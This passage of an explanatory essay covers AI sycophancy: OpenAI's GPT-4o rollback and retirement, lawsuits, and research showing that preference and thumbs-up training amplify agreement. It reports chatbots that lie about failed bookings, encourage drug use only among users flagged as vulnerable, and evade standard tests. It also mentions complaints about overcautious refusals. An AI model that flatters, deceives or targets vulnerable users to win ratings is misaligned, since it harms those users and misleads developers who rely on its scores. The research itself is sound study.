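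The company had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had published few details about it. It concluded that no launch is really small and promised to describe the known limitations of future updates.

These changes were sensible, and most added information that ratings don't contain. They still depended on managers being willing to hold back a version that users liked.

### The version OpenAI restored

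The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", and it probably was more balanced than HH. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG's sycophancy also suggests that the new thumbs reward was only part of the problem. The reward arrived with the April update, but training on side-by-side choices had begun earlier and may explain some of GG's behaviour. No published account separates the effect of that training from the effects of other changes.

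The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can hardly account for most of these cases. Cases collected by reporters also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI couldn't say how common such conversations were that spring, because its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but didn't yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

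Users complained much more loudly about HH than they had about GG, probably because people notice a sudden change more easily than a fault that has built up over several updates. OpenAI's rollback reversed the sudden change and ended many of the complaints, but left much of the underlying behaviour in place.

### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving condition-specific advice, but it still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a significant improvement in simulated mental health crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly when users felt addicted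 to chatbots.

Many users hated the change. They called GPT-5 colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Platformer considered GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing. It blamed the backlash partly on OpenAI cutting off access to GPT-4o immediately. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

Some of these users probably objected to appropriate friction, such as questions about a delusion, and others to plain curtness. OpenAI could make GPT-5 less curt without removing the friction, and tried to by offering a choice of personalities and, in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But greater warmth wouldn't satisfy someone who wants safeguards removed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that GPT-4o's admirers also objected to safeguards that detected possible health concerns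 and discouraged close relationships with the chatbot.

In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

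By December, when Altman wrote his "code red" memo on user signals, he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback, according to Schechner and colleagues. He now wanted the benefits, since internal figures showed that this training had significantly increased daily use. OpenAI could now test for sycophancy, and user feedback can teach a model useful things, so the memo didn't necessarily mean a return to the methods of April. But managers who expect user signals to increase daily use have a reason to give those signals more weight, which is what went wrong with HH.

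### Whether coming back shows usefulness

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated to the Times the company's argument that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. The argument has some merit, because people can easily switch to another assistant and few would keep using one that got everything wrong.

But HH's higher return rate didn't make it a good update. Some people in crisis came back to ChatGPT every day and used it for many hours at a time. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, both people whom ChatGPT helps and people who are doing badly can raise the return rate. To tell them apart, a developer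 needs to know how users are doing or what happens in their conversations.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure was low partly because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could be 100,000 people or more.

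People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, saying they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. By then, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the retirement. Some users tried to build their own versions using the developer access that OpenAI left open. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites an analysis by a Syracuse University researcher, who found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the protest movement.

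The protesters had serious reasons. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. A lawsuit filed in January by a mother whose child died by suicide alleges that the same model coached her child towards it. In October 2025, Altman called it a model that some users loved and that caused others harm they didn't want. An average rating isn't enough to decide whether such a model should stay available, because it combines approval from people the model helped with approval from people it was harming, and those who died can't rate it.

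OpenAI overruled the protest but still acted on some of its users' complaints, promising to address unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models.

### What the court filings add

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases over psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from June, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement and become an "irreplaceable confidant". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, similarly alleges that ChatGPT's memory drew users "further and further into engagement" by reinforcing what they had shared.

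In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be.

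Much of the dispute is about intent. The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and so does Florida's, according to PPC Land. OpenAI had presented this as an unintended result of its focus on short-term feedback, while the plaintiffs treat it as part of the design. The history of HH fits a third explanation. Employees chose the version that users preferred and returned to, which was enough to produce a model that flattered users even if nobody at OpenAI wanted one.

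OpenAI may have had reason to expect the flattery, even if it was unintended. Some staff had warned about training on user signals. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The lawsuits may eventually bring out more evidence. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). It seeks documents on user engagement and retention (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*) and also covers sycophancy (theinnovationattorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond constructively. Neither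 OpenAI's account nor the Times investigation gives the size of HH's lead in the A/B test. If the subpoenaed documents become public, they could show how large a gain in ratings and daily returns OpenAI weighed against its testers' doubts.

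## Preference data that reward agreement

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers. It hasn't published those choices, so outsiders can't count how often users picked the more flattering answer. Other preference data are public, and researchers have searched them for a bias towards agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), and later studies build on their results.

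### Four tests of sycophancy

The team first checked whether assistants trained on human feedback were sycophantic in everyday tasks. Much like the changed-wish test, the team's test sets, released as SycophancyEval, vary what the user says while keeping the right answer the same.

| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, and mentions liking or disliking it | The comments become kinder or harsher to match |
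| Are you sure? | Challenges a correct answer | The assistant apologises or switches to a wrong answer |
| Answer | Suggests an answer but admits to being unsure | The assistant's answer moves towards the suggestion |
| Mimicry | Asks about a famous poem and names the wrong poet | The assistant repeats the wrong name without correcting it |

The team tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When users challenged its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2), and GPT-4 was the most robust. Ignorance can't explain the poetry test results, because the team used only poems that every assistant could attribute correctly when asked. These assistants and rates are long out of date, but researchers still use the test sets.

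### What the raters rewarded

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues next examined what such feedback rewards. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, polite and concise they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

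P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows the feature more, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. The method starts by assuming that every weight is probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then adjusts the weights to fit the recorded choices.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was the most predictive of the 23 features. It stayed among the most predictive when the team varied the analysis, but did not always rank first. Even the strongest features changed an answer's chance of being preferred by only about six percentage points, roughly from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. GPT-4 supplied the labels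 and may have labeled some fluent falsehoods as truthful, so the regression can't perfectly separate truthfulness from matching the user's beliefs.

### Corrections against persuasive agreement

To test the choice between truth and agreement directly, the team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test prompt, a user states a misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. The team prepared a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), a helpful correction that explains the mistake, and a sycophantic answer that argues for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, the team generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

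The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. Some of that gap probably reflects a reasonable dislike of corrections that explain nothing. The preference model usually scored a helpful correction above the sycophantic answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored the sycophantic answer above the helpful correction 45% of the time.

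Human judgments were similar. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one a helpful correction and the other sycophantic. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered by agreement. Most of their errors were probably failures to recognise a false argument. Users who rate answers to their own questions can make the same error and may also enjoy being told they are right.

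Both the people and the preference model therefore favoured the truth in most cases, even against unusually persuasive falsehoods. A developer could reasonably hope that training on such choices would make an assistant more truthful overall. The result depends on how training handles the cases where the people or the model preferred agreement to the truth.

### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. They start with the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a given prompt, this is

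p_λ(y) = p₀(y) × e^(λr(y)) / Z

Here y is a possible answer, p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and r(y) is its reward. The strength of the training is λ, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The answer's new probability is p_λ(y), and the constant Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g, written E_λ[g], is then how often the trained model shows that behaviour. A small increase in λ raises the logarithm of each answer's probability by r(y) − E_λ[r], the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Weighting these changes by g and adding them up gives

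dE_λ[g]/dλ = E_λ[g × (r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(g, r)

The left side is how fast the behaviour spreads as training gets stronger. The right side is the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, which is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to receive above-average reward. Wrongful agreement therefore spreads if it is positively correlated with reward, even if no rater meant to reward it.

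For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the current rate of the behaviour and Δ is the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing answers get 0.5 more reward on average. The rate initially rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, or about ten percentage points, per unit of λ. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 higher than every correction, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e^(0.5λ). At λ = 2, this multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), from 0.43 to 1.16, and raises the rate from 30% to about 54%.

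| Training strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Rate of wrongful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 6 | 20.1 | 90% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The 56% preference in HH-RLHF corresponds to a lead of about 0.24, so training would have to be about twice as strong to have the same effect. The effect also depends on the starting rate, q. If a model almost never agrees with false claims, q is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

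The average reward can mislead when training is strong. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth, an exceptionally charming one, scores +3. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and at λ = 0.25 their share falls from 30% to 28%. At λ = 1, however, their share is 50%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high scores. A developer who checked only the averages would expect the share to keep falling as λ increased.

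Shapira and colleagues also measured the difference in reward in practice. For each SycophancyEval question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public preference models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Training with the same preference model can therefore lead an assistant to correct some mistakes and confirm others.

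### Newer datasets and public leaderboards

Since HH-RLHF was released in 2022, developers and researchers have collected preferences in other ways. One source is public votes on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries and showed them four answers at a time to capture a wider range of values.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared all three datasets. It used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched human labels on about 92% of test examples.

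| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | More agreeable answer lost | Equally agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this was harmless. When users made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer rightly won more often than it lost, by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The results for invalid claims about morals or relationships are more worrying. For these, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

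Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery. That seems right, but they report raw win rates, which, unlike Sharma's regression, don't hold other features constant. An agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer or more detailed. The datasets also differ in prompts and models as well as raters.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with a different method in *Feedback Forensics*. They had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed a trait more, then compared its marks with people's choices. One trait was agreeing with the user even when the user is factually wrong. When two answers differed on this trait, Arena voters chose the one that agreed more about 64% of the time. The figure was 32% among MultiPref's expert and non-expert annotators, and 46% in PRISM, a dataset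 that covers controversial topics.

Such differences appeared in only about one in twenty Arena comparisons. Differences in factual correctness were far more common, and in those cases Arena voters also chose the more correct answer about two-thirds of the time. So Arena votes, too, reward both truth and false agreement. However, the language model's ratings of correctness were unreliable. In a check of 101 comparisons, they matched human labellers' judgments of which answer was more correct only 64% of the time.

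Tone also affects the votes. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted its ranking for sentiment, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Better models may also sound more cheerful, so the adjustment could hide some real differences in quality.

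The experimental Maverick on the leaderboard differed from the version Meta released publicly. Findeis and colleagues compared the leaderboard version's answers, which the Arena team had published, with the public version's answers to the same prompts. The leaderboard version was more verbose and enthusiastic in nearly every comparison. Voters reward both traits, though this doesn't prove that Meta tuned the model to win votes. A developer who used Arena rank to choose between the two versions would be choosing partly on style.

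Personal advice has no answer key, which makes the bias harder to judge. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. Accepting a one-sided framing is usually more harmful than emotional validation, which can be ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026) objects that *ELEPHANT* treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy, and found that replies written to be cold could pass its tests. The preference for validation is therefore weak evidence that raters want flattery.

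Preference models still have some of the bias toward agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often open preference models went from a correct judgment to an incorrect one when the user suggested a wrong answer. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model did so on 12% of questions in one test set and 51% in another. The rates for another model, DeBERTa, ranged from 55% to 87%.

### Whether preference training is the main cause

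Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on copies of the open models SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which the developers had released from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. After this stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

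The covariance formula explains part of this. After supervised fine-tuning, SmolLM3 sided with the user's opinion 92% of the time, so q(1 − q) was about 0.07, a third of its value in the 30% example, and a reward for agreement would have had little room to raise the rate. The formula doesn't explain why preference training lowered the score in four comparisons. Those drops suggest that the data in those cases favoured other qualities more than agreement.

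All three models are small, with three to eight billion parameters. Many of their example answers came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have shaped those answers. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three model families, preferred answers in the training data activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly, on average, than rejected ones did.

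Sharma and colleagues also noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. They argued that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the one used in training didn't. For a developer who hopes user approval will correct an assistant's flattery, that failure matters more than when the flattery began.

### Better raters, expert checks and written principles

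There is some evidence that the problem lies in careless data collection, since raters for Community Alignment and MultiPref tended to prefer answers that did not agree with invalid or false claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts may share the mistakes in those prompts, so independent raters should produce less biased data. Existing datasets differ in too many ways to test this.

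Expertise seems to help a little. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts rewarded the same traits, but experts did so less strongly. On a scale from −1 to 1, experts' preference for longer answers was about 0.31, compared with 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, an AI rater. The traits with the largest differences between these groups all concern style, so they don't show whether experts are better at rejecting false agreement. Experts probably would be better at this on hard misconceptions if they knew the subject or could look it up, but Sharma's crowdworkers couldn't look things up.

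Written principles are cheaper than experts, because a language model can apply them to millions of answers. Sharma and colleagues found that answers selected with Claude 2's preference model were less sycophantic when the model was also given a written request for truth. But the wording of a principle can reintroduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

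They then used each set of rules to train a small Llama model, and trained another copy on rules that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for models trained on neutral rules. The gap between the two groups grew with training, as the formula predicts, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. Written rules can evidently reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, though neither effect was large in this experiment.

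Developers can also correct the preference model instead of the data. *One Bias After Another* tried to remove the internal pattern that separates agreement from disagreement. This cut one model's rate of giving in from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test set, but raised another's from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths questions. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports steadier results with a method that separates the bias from what else a preference model learns. The accuracy of a model trained this way stayed within five percentage points of one trained on unbiased data, while an ordinary preference model fell to 47% in the worst case, about the same as guessing. However, the researchers had added the bias to the data themselves, so they knew what to look for.

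Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on answers that agree with a false claim, just large enough to stop training from making them more common. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels the extra reward and keeps agreement with false claims at 30%. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect both that a claim is false and that an answer endorses it, and training may produce answers that evade the detector. The penalty also doesn't reduce existing sycophancy, so a model that starts out agreeing with nine in ten false claims would still do so afterwards.

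## Thumbs-up ratings in a training simulation and in Claude conversations

Developers can also train directly on thumbs ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update. Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the possible effects of such training. It simulated the users with language models because repeatedly releasing a worsening chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

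### Four settings and a simulated thumb

The team chose four settings in which it expected users to reward the wrong thing.

| Setting | What the user does | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes an urge to drink, gamble or steal, and hopes for approval | Encourage the urge and leave out the risks |
| Booking help | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking; the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
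| Advice on actions | Wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings. The chatbot in the main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In three settings, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did both in the advice setting because Llama wasn't realistic enough as the user there.

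Real users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, and the language models were bad at imitating this. The team therefore ranked the conversations by rating and treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. It trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers. The retrained chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

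At first, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere because its developer had trained it for safety. Within a few rounds of training, it showed the behaviors in the right-hand column, and it became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Some of this was built into the set-up. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took the risky step had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that these details are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. It isn't surprising that a chatbot learns to encourage users when they all reward it for doing so. The speed is more informative, since a simple training method overcame the model's safety training in a few rounds.

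### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

The team thought it implausible that everyone who talks to a chatbot about a harmful urge would reward encouragement, since many would rate a hard truth higher. For the therapy setting, it therefore split the users into two groups and gave the chatbot notes on each user, much like the memory that commercial assistants keep. Vulnerable users, whom the notes described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the others, described as making their own decisions, rewarded appropriate advice.

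Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. A version trained with 10% vulnerable users was given two versions of a conversation in which a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. His history and question are the same in both, but the notes about him differ. When the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it tells him to go ahead. When they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, it challenges the idea and looks for other ways to cope.

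A hypothetical example shows why this raises ratings. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 out of 10 and encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are as follows.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 8.02 |

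A chatbot that can't tell the users apart scores highest by giving sound advice, because 98% of them reward it. If it can identify the vulnerable users, it gains five points in each conversation with them by departing from sound advice, and loses nothing with other users. The amplification formula from the work on preference data applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt here includes the notes on the user, so ratings from ordinary users don't protect vulnerable ones, however many ordinary users reward good advice.

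The developer sees the average rise from 7.92 to 8.02, which looks like a modest improvement. Reading conversations may not reveal the problem either, because someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user.

A chatbot can target vulnerable users only as precisely as it can recognise them. If p is the chance that a user is vulnerable, encouragement averages 9p + 2(1 − p) and sound advice averages 4p + 8(1 − p), so encouragement does better only when p is above 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are vulnerable, a weak sign of vulnerability is enough to pass that threshold. If 2% are, the sign has to be about 59 times as common among vulnerable users as among the others. The notes in the simulation supplied a sign that strong for every vulnerable user. Real users give less clear signs, so a real assistant would probably miss some vulnerable people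 and mistake some others for vulnerable.

Follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both groups fit this account. In one, the notes differed only in whether they said the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the gullible users, perhaps because a safety-trained model is at first more careful when a note says someone is gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

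Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. Users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they later rate.

### Remedies and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot trained this way stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, which is harder to notice.

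Standard tests mostly missed the harmful behaviour. On two parts of SycophancyEval and a test of toxic language, even the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Such tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples even improved the scores while the chatbot went on encouraging vulnerable users. To detect the harm, a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training, which outsiders seldom have.

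*LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a later paper, shows that training on user feedback has another weakness, because a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can plant false information in the answers that all users receive.

### Disempowerment potential in real conversations

Simulated users reward whatever their instructions lead them to reward, so the simulation couldn't show how real people rate harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, examines ratings that people gave Claude. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the study of HH-RLHF, wrote it with Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud.

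The four authors call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a patient who relies on a doctor's knowledge and could come to harm, depending on what the doctor does.

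Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
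| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These categories are narrower than their names suggest. If a user declares that her sister is selfish and the assistant sympathises, this doesn't count as value judgment distortion, because the user made the judgment herself. The measure therefore leaves out some social sycophancy. It would count if she kept asking whether her sister was selfish and adopted the assistant's verdict. Role-play doesn't count as reality distortion if the user recognises it as such.

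To estimate how common these conversations are, the researchers started with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving about 110,000 for full classification. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but by the paper's estimate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

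Users usually asked for what they got. The assistant more often confirmed suspicions that users already had, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented the false beliefs itself. Users then built on each confirmation. In the moral cases, people asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely questioned the verdict. In the action cases, they asked for complete messages to partners and relatives and appeared to send them unchanged. Anthropic describes these users as giving up their judgment voluntarily, with Claude going along.

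### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time but rated ones for longer. The approval results are based on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion scored above that baseline for all three kinds. The same pattern held within each subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate more generously when they talk about their relationships than about code.

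The authors also looked for signs that a distortion had really happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. Here the ratings diverged.

| Kind of distortion | Potential only, moderate or severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

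The difference probably depends on what the users knew. People who had sent a message that Claude drafted sometimes returned to say that they instantly regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them. Some had lost a relationship or made a quarrel worse. They could see the damage and connect it with the advice. People who had adopted a false belief typically thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some later ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, but most still held the belief, so from their point of view the conversation had gone well.

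The ratings therefore reflected only the harm that users had noticed by the time they clicked. Satisfaction scores are worst at detecting distorted beliefs, because a user who recognised the distortion would no longer hold the belief.

These results partly reflect how the classifier works. Its criteria for severe reality distortion describe a user who rarely or never pushes back, and repeated pushback usually lowers the severity rating. Users who are annoyed by flattery and argue with it are therefore less likely to be in the flagged group than grateful users, who also click thumbs-up. The classifier also treats expressions of regret as a sign that an action was distorted, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence of what users in general prefer than they first appear. They still matter to a developer who relies on the thumbs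 positivity rate, because conversations that confirm people's delusions raise it.

The result for distorted value judgments is the least certain. No confirmed example was found to test that classifier on, and it detected no cases in the 1.5 million conversations from December.

Timing may also explain a little of the gap. The monthly positivity rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential also became more common, especially after May 2025, so they come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their positivity rate at about 80.7%, nearly a percentage point above the baseline.

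Neither trend necessarily caused the other. Claude's abilities improved during the year, which could have raised the ratings and reduced complaints about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to confide in it. But a developer who watched only the positivity rate would have seen nearly steady improvement and missed the growing share of potentially harmful conversations.

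The paper also reports that in months when mental health conversations made up more of the rated sample, a larger share of them had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. For software the correlation was −0.92. This comparison adds little because almost any two quantities that rise steadily over the same 14 months will correlate strongly, and the paper warns against reading it as a preference.

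### What a preference model chose

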